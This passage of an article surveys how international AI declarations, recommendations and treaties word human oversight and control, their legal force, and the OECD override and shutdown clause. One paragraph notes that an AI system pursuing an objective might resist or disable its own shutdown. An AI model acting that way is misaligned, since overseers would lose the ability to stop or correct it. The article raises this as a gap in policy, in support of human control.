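# Human control commitments in international AI declarations and conventions

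## The documents and the words they use for human control

Human control commitments are passages in international texts on artificial intelligence (AI) in which governments promise, or ask others to ensure, that people can oversee, direct or stop AI systems, or keep the final say. States have written such passages since 2019, for civil uses of AI such as welfare and medicine and, separately, for weapons. Their wording varies widely. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) asks for mechanisms to ensure that AI systems that risk causing undue harm "can be overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed". *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, warns of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

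The two passages have little in common beyond the subject of control. The OECD clause calls for a way to switch a system off. The Bletchley phrase describes the risk that a very capable system might pursue something other than what people intended ("alignment" is the field's word for the match between the two). The sentence containing that phrase does not call for any action.

### Who writes these texts

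The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a group of 38 mostly wealthy states. More than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions and universities met four times between September 2018 and February 2019 to prepare its Recommendation. A committee of officials approved a draft in March 2019, and ministers adopted it that May. Within weeks, the G20, a forum of large economies, took its own AI principles from the OECD's. The OECD has since revised the Recommendation twice, and it added the clause on overriding systems in the second revision, in May 2024.

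Nearly every state in the world belongs to the UN General Assembly and to UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 European states that writes treaties and is separate from the European Union. Regional bodies such as the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and the African Union have produced texts for their own members.

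Summit declarations are made less formally. A government invites the states it chooses, and those that attend endorse a statement. The United Kingdom did this at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea and France hosted the next two summits. On the military side, the Netherlands and South Korea lead a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), and the United States has gathered support for its own declaration.

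States also discuss autonomous weapons in an older forum, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). They adopted the convention in 1980 to ban or restrict conventional weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, and its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Once activated, autonomous weapons select and engage targets without further human intervention, and the person who activates one may not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) does the detailed work. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026* (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapons systems), the group had ten days of meetings in 2026 to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". Its chair told a preparatory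 meeting that the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September (United Nations transcript, 2026).

### The main texts by date

| Date | Text | Issuing body | States | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence | OECD | 38 members today, plus other adherents | Civil |
| June 2019 | G20 AI Principles | G20 | 19 and the EU | Civil |
| 2019 | Guiding principles on autonomous weapons | CCW | 125 | Military |
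| November 2021 | Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | UNESCO | 193 | Civil |
| February 2023 | REAIM Call to Action | Summit led by the Netherlands and South Korea | Open list | Military |
| February 2023 | Political Declaration on military AI | United States | Open list | Military |
| October 2023 | Santiago Declaration | Latin American and Caribbean governments | Governments of the region | Civil |
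| October 2023 | Hiroshima Process principles and code of conduct | G7 | 7 and the EU | Civil |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | AI Safety Summit, United Kingdom | 28 and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Civil |
| February 2024 | Guide on AI Governance and Ethics | ASEAN | 10 | Civil |
| March 2024 | Resolution 78/265 | UN General Assembly | 193 | Civil |
| May 2024 | Framework Convention on AI | Council of Europe | 46 members; open to others | Civil |
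| May 2024 | Seoul Declaration | AI Seoul Summit, South Korea | 10 and the EU | Civil |
| July 2024 | Continental AI Strategy | African Union | 55 | Civil |
| September 2024 | Global Digital Compact | UN General Assembly | 193 | Civil |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | AI Action Summit, France | Open list | Civil |
| July 2025 | Leaders' statement on AI governance | BRICS | Members of the group | Civil |
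| November 2025 | Resolution L.41 on autonomous weapons | First Committee, UN General Assembly | 156 in favour | Military |
| September 2026 | Final report of the GGE | CCW | Consensus of the group | Military |
| October 2026 | Resolution on autonomous weapons | First Committee, UN General Assembly | 163 in favour | Military |
| November 2026 | Decision of the Seventh Review Conference | CCW | 128 | Military |

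The figures in the fourth column do not all measure the same thing. For a standing organisation, the figure is its membership, which is little guide to how strongly any one member supports the text. For the two resolutions of the First Committee, where the General Assembly deals with disarmament, it is the number of states that supported them. Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups, reported the first vote, and the International Committee of the Red Cross gave the second figure in a statement that Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes. "Open list" marks texts that states endorse one by one, so the total depends on the date. The CCW has grown since an earlier review conference, where Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* put it at 125 states, which reaffirmed the 2019 principles there. *AI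 Governance Day*, from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, includes the civil texts up to May 2024 but misprints resolution 78/265 as 78/256.

### Five words for what people do

The words oversight, control, agency, determination and judgement recur in these texts. They have different meanings, though diplomats often use them interchangeably. To see the difference, suppose a benefits office uses an AI system to refuse claims, and the system marks a woman's application for disability benefit for refusal because she sent a form in late.

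**Human oversight** means people monitoring an AI system or reviewing its results, with or without the power to change them. A supervisor who reads fifty refusals every Friday is exercising oversight, even if she can only report a bad one in a memo. The official who reviews the woman's file after she appeals is also exercising oversight. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) calls this kind of appeal "remedial" oversight because it comes after the refusal has gone out.

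**Human control** is the power of people to direct, limit or stop what a system does. The head of the office has it if she can bar the system from refusing disability claims, make it hold each refusal until a caseworker releases it, or turn it off if it starts refusing every claim. Manheim and Homewood borrow an older definition from the study of company boards, "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". They say that control works before or during operation and aims to prevent failures, while oversight mostly happens afterwards or at the management level and aims to find and correct them. Oversight that is meant to prevent harm also needs control, because alerting a supervisor to a run of wrongful refusals doesn't help next week's claimants unless somebody can halt the system.

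The boundary between oversight and control can depend on how one describes the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human quality inspector at the end. One can describe her as overseeing the line from outside, or as part of a larger system, in which case she is one of its controls. The same is true of the caseworker who checks refusals before they go in the post, so the managers have to say which description they mean. They also have to give her time to do the job. If she has three hundred refusals on her screen and one button marked "approve", then whatever her job title, she provides what Manheim and Homewood call a "veneer of human oversight".

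**Human agency** is people's capacity to make their own informed choices when AI is involved. This applies to the claimant as much as to the staff. The woman has agency if the office tells her that a program assessed her claim and on what grounds, and she can then decide whether to contest the result or ask for a person. The OECD pairs agency with oversight when it asks those who deploy or operate AI to build in "capacity for human agency and oversight".

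**Human determination** is the principle that a person or public body makes the decision and is responsible for it. If the woman goes to court, an official has to defend the refusal as the office's own decision and cannot say that the software made it.

**Human judgement** is a person's weighing of the particular case. For example, a caseworker might phone a claimant who missed a deadline, learn that she was in hospital that day, which the form has no place to record, and approve the claim. In debates on weapons, the United States prefers the formula "appropriate human judgement", under which the human involvement required depends on the weapon and its use. An office applying that formula might allow a quick look at a refused travel refund but require an hour's reading when someone could lose her whole income. Many other states ask for "meaningful human control", which means that people exercise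 real, not just nominal, control over each use of force.

An office can easily have some of these and lack the rest. Its officials may sign every refusal and defend each one in court without having weighed any of them, which is determination without judgement. Auditors may also closely study a system that nobody in the office has the authority to suspend. So a government's signature on a text that promises "oversight" does not settle whether anyone will be able to stop a system.

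### How a text is built

The adopted part of the OECD Recommendation is a single sentence about five pages long, with "THE COUNCIL" as its subject. The preamble comes first. Its paragraphs begin with participles ("HAVING REGARD", "RECOGNISING", "CONSIDERING") and set out the members' reasons and the background they take as agreed. The operative text, which contains the commitments, recommendations and decisions, begins at the first main verb, "AGREES". Sometimes only a word ending marks the difference, as with "UNDERLINING" in the preamble and "UNDERLINES" in the operative text.

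The operative verbs also differ in strength and in whom they address. The OECD Council "RECOMMENDS" principles to governments, "CALLS ON" the companies and agencies that build or use AI, "INVITES" outsiders to join and "INSTRUCTS" only its own committee. Qualifiers within each clause also affect its strength. Mechanisms for overriding a system "should be in place, as appropriate", which leaves considerable discretion to whoever decides what is appropriate. OECD Recommendations do not legally bind states.

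Some instruments have a third layer, which is commentary on the text. A Council of Europe convention comes with an explanatory report that comments on the meaning of its articles. The report helps people interpret the treaty but adds no duties to it. The OECD's Recommendation has no explanatory report, but the organisation prints several pages of background information in front of it. According to these pages, the 2024 revision was meant to ensure that dangerous systems could be safely overridden, repaired or decommissioned "by human interaction". The operative clause omits those three words and does not specify who or what should do the overriding.

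In the benefits office, a second program that suspended the first whenever refusals spiked would seem to satisfy the clause that ministers adopted, with no person involved, but it would fit poorly with the background commentary. Where the two differ, the clause prevails, and the OECD cautions that opinions in its additional material "do not necessarily reflect the official views of OECD Member countries". The phrase about human interaction comes from the commentary, so it is a mistake to quote it as an OECD commitment.

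Summit declarations have no such structure. The text that the UK government published after Bletchley is continuous prose in the first person plural, so the reader has to judge each statement by its verb: "we recognise", "we affirm", "we encourage", "we resolve". "Appropriate human oversight" is one of ten or so subjects that the governments agree need to be addressed. The phrase about alignment with human intent comes later, in a description of what might go wrong with the most advanced models. "Issues of control" appears again where the governments encourage developers and others to be open about their plans to prevent them. The signatories resolve to cooperate on these models so as to "identify, understand and as appropriate act".

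### Why diplomats argue over single words

Under a consensus rule, any participant can reject the whole text over one word. The CCW has 128 parties, and any one of them can block an agreement, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) points out. Negotiators usually resolve such disputes by choosing a word that both sides can accept because each reads it differently. "Instrument", for example, can mean a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines.

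The CCW's Seventh Review Conference was scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026 (Reaching Critical Will, *2026 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)*), but the talks ran past four in the morning on the 21st. Diplomats told Reuters that they had spent hours of that night on a handful of words (Farge, 2026, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*). One was "negotiate", which some delegations refused to accept in the mandate, the conference's president said afterwards. The General Assembly's committee had already been careful with the word in 2025, when it asked the CCW's parties to complete their elements "with a view to future negotiation".

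The parties settled on the verb "elaborate" in their final decision (Stanciuc 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* uses "develop" instead. The difference is probably one of translation, since the article relies on a Swiss broadcaster that works in French, where *élaborer* can mean either.

"Elaborating" an instrument suggests drafting it and deciding later what the draft will become, while "negotiating" one suggests bargaining over the terms of an agreement that states will then be expected to join. Governments that opposed binding rules could therefore accept the mandate without conceding that a treaty would follow. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium, Austria and others that wanted a treaty softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing, according to a Brazilian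 diplomat whom Stanciuc cites from Politico's reporting. They could still point out that the decision did not rule out a treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters the same morning that the path to a binding instrument was "still open", Anews reported. The experts now have two years to write the instrument and recommend its legal form.

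## What legal force these documents have

The experts working on autonomous weapons have to recommend a legal form because the same words can bind a state in one kind of document and not in another. Article 2 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1980) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that international law governs, "whatever its particular designation". A document's legal force depends on whether the governments meant to create legal obligations, not on its title. States could make a binding agreement and call it a declaration, and a "compact" or a "code" may have no legal force.

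### From signature to obligation

A state becomes bound by a treaty in stages. First, negotiators adopt a text, which fixes the wording but does not bind any state. Each government then decides whether to consent to be bound. Signing is enough if the treaty gives it that effect, but many treaties also require ratification, in which the state formally confirms its consent, often after a vote in parliament.

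Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it has only a limited duty not to do anything that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose". That duty ends if the state makes clear that it no longer intends to join. A state that has signed but not ratified the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, for example, doesn't yet have to set up the supervisory body that the convention requires of its parties.

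The last stage is entry into force. Marc Rotenberg, who took part in drafting the Framework Convention, has republished it with its explanatory report (Rotenberg (2025), in *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). Under Article 30, five signatories have to ratify, at least three of them Council of Europe members. The treaty then takes effect on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed, so if the fifth ratification arrived on 10 January, the date would be 1 May. No signatory had ratified by March 2026, according to Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026), in *What Does AI Success Look Like?*

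A state can ratify a treaty years before the treaty becomes binding. States concluded the Vienna Convention in May 1969 and the United Kingdom ratified it in June 1971, but it did not enter into force, and so bound no one, until January 1980.

Once a treaty is in force, its parties must perform it in good faith, and they can't use their own national law as an excuse for not doing so. The treaty doesn't bind states that haven't joined it. It usually doesn't bind companies either, and they have to change their behaviour only when a government makes or enforces a domestic rule. European Union regulations are an exception. Golpayegani and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act applies directly to companies operating in the single market and that people can rely on it in national courts.

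### The scale of legal force

Most of the texts on human control are not treaties. Their status depends on the powers that states gave the adopting body in its founding treaty. The founding treaties are UNESCO's *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022), the OECD's founding convention and the UN Charter.

| Type of text | Provision behind it | What a state owes | Example |
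|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Vienna Convention, Article 26 | Performance in good faith, once in force | Framework Convention on AI |
| OECD Council recommendation | OECD Convention, Article 5(b) | Best efforts, as a political commitment | Recommendation on AI |
| UNESCO recommendation | UNESCO Constitution, Article IV(4) | Submission to its national authorities within a year | Recommendation on the Ethics of AI |
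| General Assembly resolution | UN Charter, Articles 10 and 11 | Generally no duty to comply | Resolution 78/265 |
| Political declaration | None | A political promise only | Bletchley Declaration |
| Company pledge | None | Nothing, because the promise is the company's | Safety commitments made at the Seoul summit |

Article 5 also allows the OECD Council to take decisions, which bind every member that does not abstain, so the OECD could in principle have gone further than a recommendation on AI. But *The Legal Effects of the OECD Commentary as a Non Binding Recommendation* (2010) describes such decisions as rare, so it was normal to choose a recommendation. The OECD describes a recommendation as carrying "an expectation that Adherents will do their best to implement" it. The 2010 study also finds a small legal duty: members have to examine whether the recommended measures are opportune.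 A government could fully meet that duty by examining the clause on overriding AI systems and deciding that the time was wrong.

UNESCO's members have a firmer procedural obligation. Each must put a recommendation before its competent authorities within a year of the session that adopted it, and the General Conference considers reports on what members then did. The recommendation itself is not binding, but these rules are, because they are in UNESCO's constitution, which is a treaty. Golpayegani and colleagues write that 193 countries "signed" the UNESCO text on AI, which is misleading because the General Conference adopts recommendations by majority vote and members do not sign them.

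The General Assembly can only make recommendations on AI and disarmament. The two votes on autonomous weapons in the previous section's table took place in the First Committee, which sends its drafts to the full Assembly for adoption. The CCW is a treaty, and its protocols bind the states that accept them, but the 2019 guiding principles are not a protocol and so do not bind states in the same way.

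The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers agreements between states, so it does not apply to company pledges. A national regulator might treat a broken public pledge as deceptive advertising under domestic consumer law, even if the company made it at an international summit.

### What the verbs and qualifiers do

The type of document determines whether a promise is binding, and the verb determines how much the state promised. For example, if the benefits office described earlier "shall ensure" that a caseworker reviews every refusal, one unreviewed refusal breaks the rule. If it "shall seek to ensure" this, it may comply by hiring reviewers, even if they then fall behind. If it "should" do so, the rule is advice that it can decline. A rule that "encourages" review leaves the office free to do nothing, and so does one that "recognises" the importance of review, because it only records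 an opinion.

The Framework Convention is a treaty, but its provisions range from obligation to encouragement. Under Article 15, parties "shall ensure" that people have effective safeguards where an AI system significantly affects their human rights, and "shall seek to ensure" that people know when they are dealing with a machine. Article 13 says only that each party "is called upon" to enable supervised test environments, and under Article 25 parties "are encouraged" to cooperate on preventing harm, so it is hard to see how a state could violate either provision.

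The most common formula is "shall adopt or maintain measures". Article 8 uses it to require parties to have measures "to ensure that adequate transparency and oversight requirements" are in place. "Maintain" allows a government to rely on existing laws. The explanatory report says measures may include "administrative and non-legally binding" ones, so a state might try to meet a binding duty on oversight by publishing guidance that its own agencies could ignore. Other parties could object that such guidance isn't "adequate", and the treaty leaves them to settle the dispute by negotiation or other peaceful means.

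Some clauses require states only to consider taking action. Under Article 16, each party "shall assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on certain uses of AI, where "it considers such uses incompatible" with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each state therefore decides for itself whether a use meets the condition that makes an assessment mandatory.

The phrase "as appropriate" can weaken a duty more or less depending on where it appears. Under Article 12, parties "shall take, as appropriate, measures" to promote reliability, so they can decide what to do and arguably whether to do anything. In Article 16, the phrase applies to how far measures should vary with the risk, so parties must still have measures.

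Under the OECD's 2019 text, AI companies and other "AI actors" should implement safeguards, "such as capacity for human determination", that are "appropriate to the context and consistent ...". The last phrase ties the standard to what is technically possible. If nobody knows a reliable way to interrupt some kind of system, a developer who builds one without that capability can claim to have met the standard, though the standard rises once somebody finds a method. The clause is also weak because "such as" makes human determination only one example of a safeguard, and "should" makes the whole clause advisory.

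### How soft law can still have effects

Soft law means international texts that state norms without creating legal obligations. It gains legal force most simply when a legislature copies it into law. The OECD (2024), in a report on the first five years of its Recommendation, wrote that countries had "started codifying" its AI principles into binding law, with key differences in approach. Some of its examples were still proposals, including Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued.

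Twice a year the OECD invites officials in about 70 jurisdictions to list their AI policies, and by January 2024 its database held 1,020 initiatives. Publishing them side by side also puts some pressure on governments that have few to list. But officials report on their own countries, and a count of policies doesn't show whether governments adopted them because of peer pressure or had planned them anyway. The report finds "progress" on the principle that included human determination. Its examples concern rights assessments, privacy, quality labels, bias and democratic values, but none is specifically about a person's power to make the decision.

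Courts can use a non-binding text to interpret a binding one. Under Articles 31 and 32 of the Vienna Convention, judges start from the ordinary meaning of a treaty's words, in context and in light of its purpose. If the meaning is still unclear, they can turn to the preparatory work and the circumstances in which the treaty was concluded. According to the Framework Convention's explanatory report, its negotiators took the OECD and UNESCO recommendations into account and drew inspiration from parts of the Bletchley Declaration. A court unsure what "oversight" means in Article 8 would therefore have a reason to read those texts. Similarly, courts in many countries have for decades consulted the OECD's non-binding commentary on its model tax treaty when interpreting actual tax treaties.

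Soft law can also serve as evidence of customary law. A customary rule binds states without a treaty, but only if they generally follow it and do so because they believe the law requires it. General Assembly resolutions can help to prove that belief. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice accepted this in principle but found that the resolutions before it did not prove it, because several had drawn substantial numbers of negative votes and abstentions. The large majorities for the recent resolutions on autonomous weapons would avoid part of that problem. But in 2025 states asked for work towards a later negotiation, which suggests that they don't think a customary rule exists yet.

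### How the OECD definition became law

The best-documented case of soft law on AI becoming binding law is the OECD's definition of an "AI system", which the OECD Council revised on 8 November 2023. The 2019 version referred to "human-defined objectives". The revised version allows for explicit or implicit objectives, adds "content" to the list of outputs to cover generative AI, and reflects the fact that some systems keep changing after deployment.

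The European Parliament adopted the AI Act four months later, on 13 March 2024, and the Council of Europe adopted its convention on 17 May. Both use the new definition with small changes, describing an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. According to the convention's explanatory report, the drafters chose this definition because of the quality of the OECD's work and because they wanted to harmonise terms across different instruments.

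None of the OECD's control clauses has clearly passed into binding law. The OECD report proposed the override clause in April 2024, citing the discussions about loss of control at Bletchley. By then the European Parliament had passed the AI Act. The Framework Convention followed within weeks of the OECD's revision in May. Its Article 8 includes "oversight requirements" but nothing about overriding or shutting down a system.

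Article 14 of the AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The European Commission proposed this rule in 2021, three years before the OECD's clause, so a likelier source is the EU's own *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* of 2019. Those non-binding guidelines, written by an expert group that the Commission had appointed, list "human agency and oversight" as their first requirement. So a control principle did pass from soft law into binding law, within an organisation that could legislate. The OECD may even have borrowed the EU's wording, since it replaced "human determination" with "human agency and oversight" in 2024.

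This difference isn't very surprising. Any law on AI needs a definition of AI, and borrowing one saves work. A shutdown clause imposes a duty that somebody can fail to meet, so each legislature has more reason to argue over its terms.

### A first step or a substitute

People who favour non-binding texts see them as a first step. Governments can agree on them quickly, revise them as the technology changes and develop a common vocabulary before accepting legal risk. The Framework Convention fits this view. Its explanatory report lists seven earlier instruments that the negotiators took into account, and all but the AI Act were non-binding.

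Critics reply that a declaration can take the place of a law, because a minister who has signed a promise of human oversight can point to it when asked for legislation, and can sign another when the first looks dated. Of the 21 texts in the previous section's table, only the Framework Convention is a treaty. Golpayegani and colleagues conclude that the early AI texts had less practical effect because they were non-binding, and they want institutions to move beyond high-level principles. On weapons, the decision to elaborate an instrument came seven years after the CCW's guiding principles. However, the consensus rule could account for much of that delay, and it would have applied even without the principles.

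Both sides need to know what governments would have done without soft law, which nobody can observe. Golpayegani and colleagues describe the AI Act as a response to the gap that non-binding texts had left. Either side could cite this, as evidence that the principles led to legislation or that the EU had to legislate because they hadn't worked. The OECD's definition supports the first-step view less than it seems to, because the EU and the Council of Europe were already writing binding rules when the OECD revised it. Better evidence would be a government that passed a law on human control because it had signed a declaration, with no earlier plans for one.

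## Override and safe shutdown in the OECD and G20 principles

The OECD has written its AI principles twice, in 2019 and again in May 2024, so one can put the versions side by side and see which commitments on human control governments added and which they dropped. (The revision in between, in November 2023, changed only the definition of an AI system.)

| Subject | 2019 text | May 2024 text |
|---|---|---|
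| Example of a safeguard, 1.2(b) | "capacity for human determination" | "capacity for human agency and oversight" |
| Risks tied to that safeguard | None named | Use outside the intended purpose, and misuse, deliberate or not |
| Override, repair and decommissioning | Nothing | New clause, 1.4(b) |
| Information integrity | Nothing | New clause, 1.4(c) |
| Traceability and risk management | Principle 1.4 | Principle 1.5 |
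| Plain information for people affected, 1.3 | On the factors and logic behind a result | Also on data sources and processes, but only "where feasible and useful" |
| Next report to the Council | Within five years, then regularly | Within five years, then at least every ten |

### From determination to oversight

If the woman whose disability claim was refused cited Principle 1.2(b) against the benefits office, she could argue under the 2019 wording that the office should at least have been able to hand the decision to an official. The office has an easier reply under the 2024 wording, because the supervisor's Friday reading counts as oversight even if no official ever decides a claim. The difference is smaller than it looks, though, because the 2019 text called only for a "capacity", so software could have decided nearly every claim as long as a person was able to step in.

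The OECD explained in its 2024 report to the Council that it added the words about misuse to 1.2(b) because people can use an AI system for tasks its designers never planned, attackers can use it for cyberattacks or disinformation, and others may misuse it by mistake. It did not explain the loss of "determination". Neither the report's summary of proposed changes to the principle nor the list of 2024 updates that the OECD prints in front of the Recommendation mentions the substitution. Perhaps the drafters saw the two phrases as equivalent and picked the more familiar one.

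The report also suggested firmer wording than ministers adopted, calling for "robust" safeguards, "including" human agency and oversight throughout a system's life. The adopted clause omits "robust" and keeps "such as" from the 2019 version, so oversight is still only an example.

The change to Principle 1.3 affects the claimant more directly, since she can't contest a refusal she doesn't understand. The 2024 text widens the range of information she should get, but an office can now say that a plain explanation wasn't feasible or wouldn't have been useful. She should still get information that lets her challenge the result.

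### Taking the override clause apart

Principle 1.4(b) opens with "Mechanisms should be in place, as appropriate", without specifying who must provide them. In 2019, Principle 1.4 also included duties on traceability and risk management, both assigned to "AI actors", the OECD's term for everyone with an active role in an AI system's lifecycle. The OECD moved those duties to Principle 1.5 in 2024, and neither of the clauses that replaced them names a responsible actor.

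This matters when several organisations share a system. Suppose one company trained the model behind the benefits software, a second adapted it and runs it on its own servers, and the office bought the result. The office can stop using the software and the second company can switch off the servers, but perhaps only the first can correct the model. The Recommendation calls on all of them to apply the principles "according to their respective roles", but each could still honestly believe that another was responsible for the override.

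The OECD Recommendation says override and safe shutdown mechanisms should work if a system risks causing "undue harm" or shows "undesired behaviour". Either condition is enough, and the harm need not have happened yet. But "undue" implies that some harm is acceptable, and the OECD gives no threshold. "Undesired behaviour" is broad enough to cover a system that does something odd but harmless. It is also unclear whose wishes count. If benefits software refuses too many sick people, the claimants will consider its behaviour undesired, but an office head who is pleased with the savings will not. The Recommendation defines five terms, but neither of these.

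Because "as appropriate" follows "in place", it qualifies whether a mechanism is needed at all. That is reasonable for a spam filter, but it would also let a developer decide that an override for a much more dangerous system was inappropriate because of what the override would cost.

The override clause has no limit based on technical feasibility, whereas Principle 1.2(b) refers to the state of the art and the clause on information integrity applies only "where technically feasible". A developer who built a system that nobody knew how to stop would therefore have to argue that a way of stopping it wasn't appropriate, which is harder to defend in public than saying that it wasn't possible.

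In its report of 24 April 2024, the OECD proposed mechanisms to ensure that such systems could be overridden, repaired or decommissioned "as needed". The clause that ministers adopted on 3 May also includes the word "safely" and the phrase "as appropriate", which weakens the clause. The report may paraphrase draft revisions that the OECD prepared alongside it, so these may not be last-minute amendments.

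Under the clause, people should be able to override, repair "and/or" decommission a system "as needed". Overriding a system means setting aside what it is doing or has decided, repairing it means correcting the fault, and decommissioning it means taking it out of service. Because of the "and/or", a supplier that could repair a faulty model within a month but couldn't halt it in the meantime could claim to have met the clause. That would be a poor reading of "as needed", but the text doesn't rule it out. None of the three verbs clearly means an emergency stop, though "overridden" comes close.

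"Safely" is a useful addition because switching a system off can also cause harm. If benefits software also pays approved claims, shutting it down the day before payments are due leaves people without their money. But an operator could also cite the word to justify keeping a bad system running while planning an orderly shutdown.

The phrase "by human interaction" appears in the OECD's background summary but not in the clause or in the April report's proposal. Even if ministers had adopted it, the phrase would have required little of the person involved. A technician who presses a key whenever a monitoring program prompts him is interacting with the system, even if he doesn't know what it does and has no authority to refuse.

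### What the clause leaves out

The clause gives nobody the authority to order an override. The Recommendation's definition of a system's lifecycle ends with the phase "retire/decommission" and allows a system to be retired at any point during operation, but it doesn't name who decides either. The clause also sets no time limit, so it doesn't distinguish between stopping a run of wrongful refusals within minutes and stopping it after a quarterly review.

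The override clause also doesn't mention systems that resist shutdown. An AI system that pursues an objective might try to prevent its own shutdown, since it can't reach the objective once it is off. The word "ensure" can be read to cover such resistance, because a stop button that the system can disable doesn't ensure that people can override it, whatever the designers intended. But the clause doesn't call for developers to test for resistance, and without a test they may not discover that the button fails until they need it.

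Copies are a harder problem, because a developer that publishes a model can't decommission the copies other people download and run. In principle, everyone who operates a copy is an AI actor and should have their own mechanism, but someone who stole the model is unlikely to follow the OECD Recommendation. In the same revision, the OECD began encouraging governments to invest in open-source tools, which it describes in its report as critical to AI's development so far. If those tools include models, the two parts of the text are in tension, and the OECD doesn't explain how to reconcile them.

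The remaining clause of Principle 1.4, clause (c), calls for mechanisms "to bolster information integrity", meaning people's ability to get accurate information from a range of sources, while respecting freedom of expression. These mechanisms are unrelated to the ones for stopping a system in the override clause. The OECD added clause (c) because generative AI makes convincing false content easy to produce.

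### Where the clause came from

The April report explains the override clause in only one sentence, which cites the Bletchley discussions about loss of control and the summits then planned for South Korea and France. When the OECD surveyed its members in December 2023 about the risks of advanced AI, most ranked cybersecurity threats and disinformation highest. Three governments added other risks, but none added loss of control. The idea for the clause therefore seems to have come more from the summits than from the survey.

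This evidence is weak because only seven respondents answered the question, and they chose from a preset list. Governments also placed aligning AI systems' objectives with human values among the more important policy priorities, which reflects a similar concern.

### Signs of implementation

The OECD wrote its 2024 report before the override clause existed, so the report can't show whether anyone has followed the clause. It does show how the OECD judges implementation, which is through a policy survey with fields such as budget and target group. Of the survey's 1,020 entries, 850 came from the EU and the 46 governments that had adhered to the Recommendation. A country could complete the survey without anyone checking whether a particular system can be stopped.

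The OECD concluded from these entries and other material that "evidence indicates progress" on each of its ten principles. Because it used the same words for all ten, the conclusion is not very informative. The examples under Principle 1.4 include a Canadian rule that federal bodies publish an impact assessment before launching an automated decision system, a planned national data dictionary in Türkiye, and laws on self-driving cars in six countries. The OECD doesn't discuss whether any of them gives a person the power to shut a system down.

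Governments were more cautious. Some told the OECD that their main difficulty was turning broad principles into practical measures, and some asked for better monitoring and benchmarking. Several thought the principles could not deal with AI's risks without further measures such as regulation. The override clause should be easier to put into practice than most of the principles, since an engineer can at least test whether a system stops.

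In June 2026, the OECD's web page explaining the principle, *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, included the override clause at the top but gave no advice on how to build an override or whom to put in charge of it. The explanation below the clause still gave two ways to keep systems safe, traceability and risk management, although the OECD had moved those duties to another principle two years earlier.

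The OECD committee responsible for the Recommendation doesn't have to report on it again until May 2029, and after that it may leave ten years between reports. Before the next report, evidence that the clause has influenced policy would have to come from individual governments, for example a purchasing rule or a regulator's order that cites it. A national law requiring a stop button would not be enough, because, like the EU's rule, it might not be based on the OECD's clause.

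### The G20 still uses the 2019 wording

The G20's digital and trade ministers met in Tsukuba, Japan, on 8 and 9 June 2019. They attached the OECD's text to their statement as an annex, which they described as non-binding (G20, 2019). The G20 "supports" the five principles, including the "capacity for human determination", but only "takes note of" the recommendations on national policy. The annex has no override clause because the OECD's text did not have one at the time.

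The G20 version matters because the group includes China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, none of which had adhered to the OECD Recommendation by December 2023. They supported the 2019 principles through the annex, but did not thereby accept later OECD revisions, since the annex is a separate document that those revisions don't alter.

The G20's more recent texts don't reflect the 2024 change. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted G20 Rio de Janeiro Leaders' Declaration*, a summary of the leaders' text of November 2024, mentions safety and accountability but not overriding systems, although a summary can easily miss a phrase. In September 2025, the G20's *Chair's Statement* (2025), from a meeting of its AI task force in Cape Town, referred to the principles as "adopted in 2019".

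Two months later in Johannesburg, G20 leaders reaffirmed "the G20 AI principles" without mentioning any revision. They also listed "appropriate human oversight" among a dozen matters that "must be addressed", much as governments had at Bletchley. Their passage on AI does not mention override or shutdown. As of that summit, the G20 had not adopted the OECD's new clause on stopping a system, and its principles still contained the reference to human determination that the OECD had removed from its own.

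## The final human decision in the UNESCO Recommendation

The OECD removed the phrase "human determination" from its principles in 2024, but UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence*, which its General Conference adopted on 23 November 2021, still contains it. One of the Recommendation's ten principles, "Human oversight and determination", consists of paragraphs 35 and 36. The firmest sentence on who should decide is in paragraph 26, under a principle about proportionality.

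Most of paragraph 26 concerns whether using AI for a given purpose is justified. The AI method should be proportionate to a legitimate aim, respect human rights, suit the context and rest on rigorous science. The paragraph also states that "final human determination should apply" to decisions whose impact is "irreversible or difficult to reverse" or that "may involve life and death decisions".

Under paragraph 35, governments should make sure that people can trace ethical and legal responsibility for every stage of a system's life to "physical persons or to existing legal entities". Oversight therefore includes oversight by individuals and "inclusive public oversight, as appropriate".

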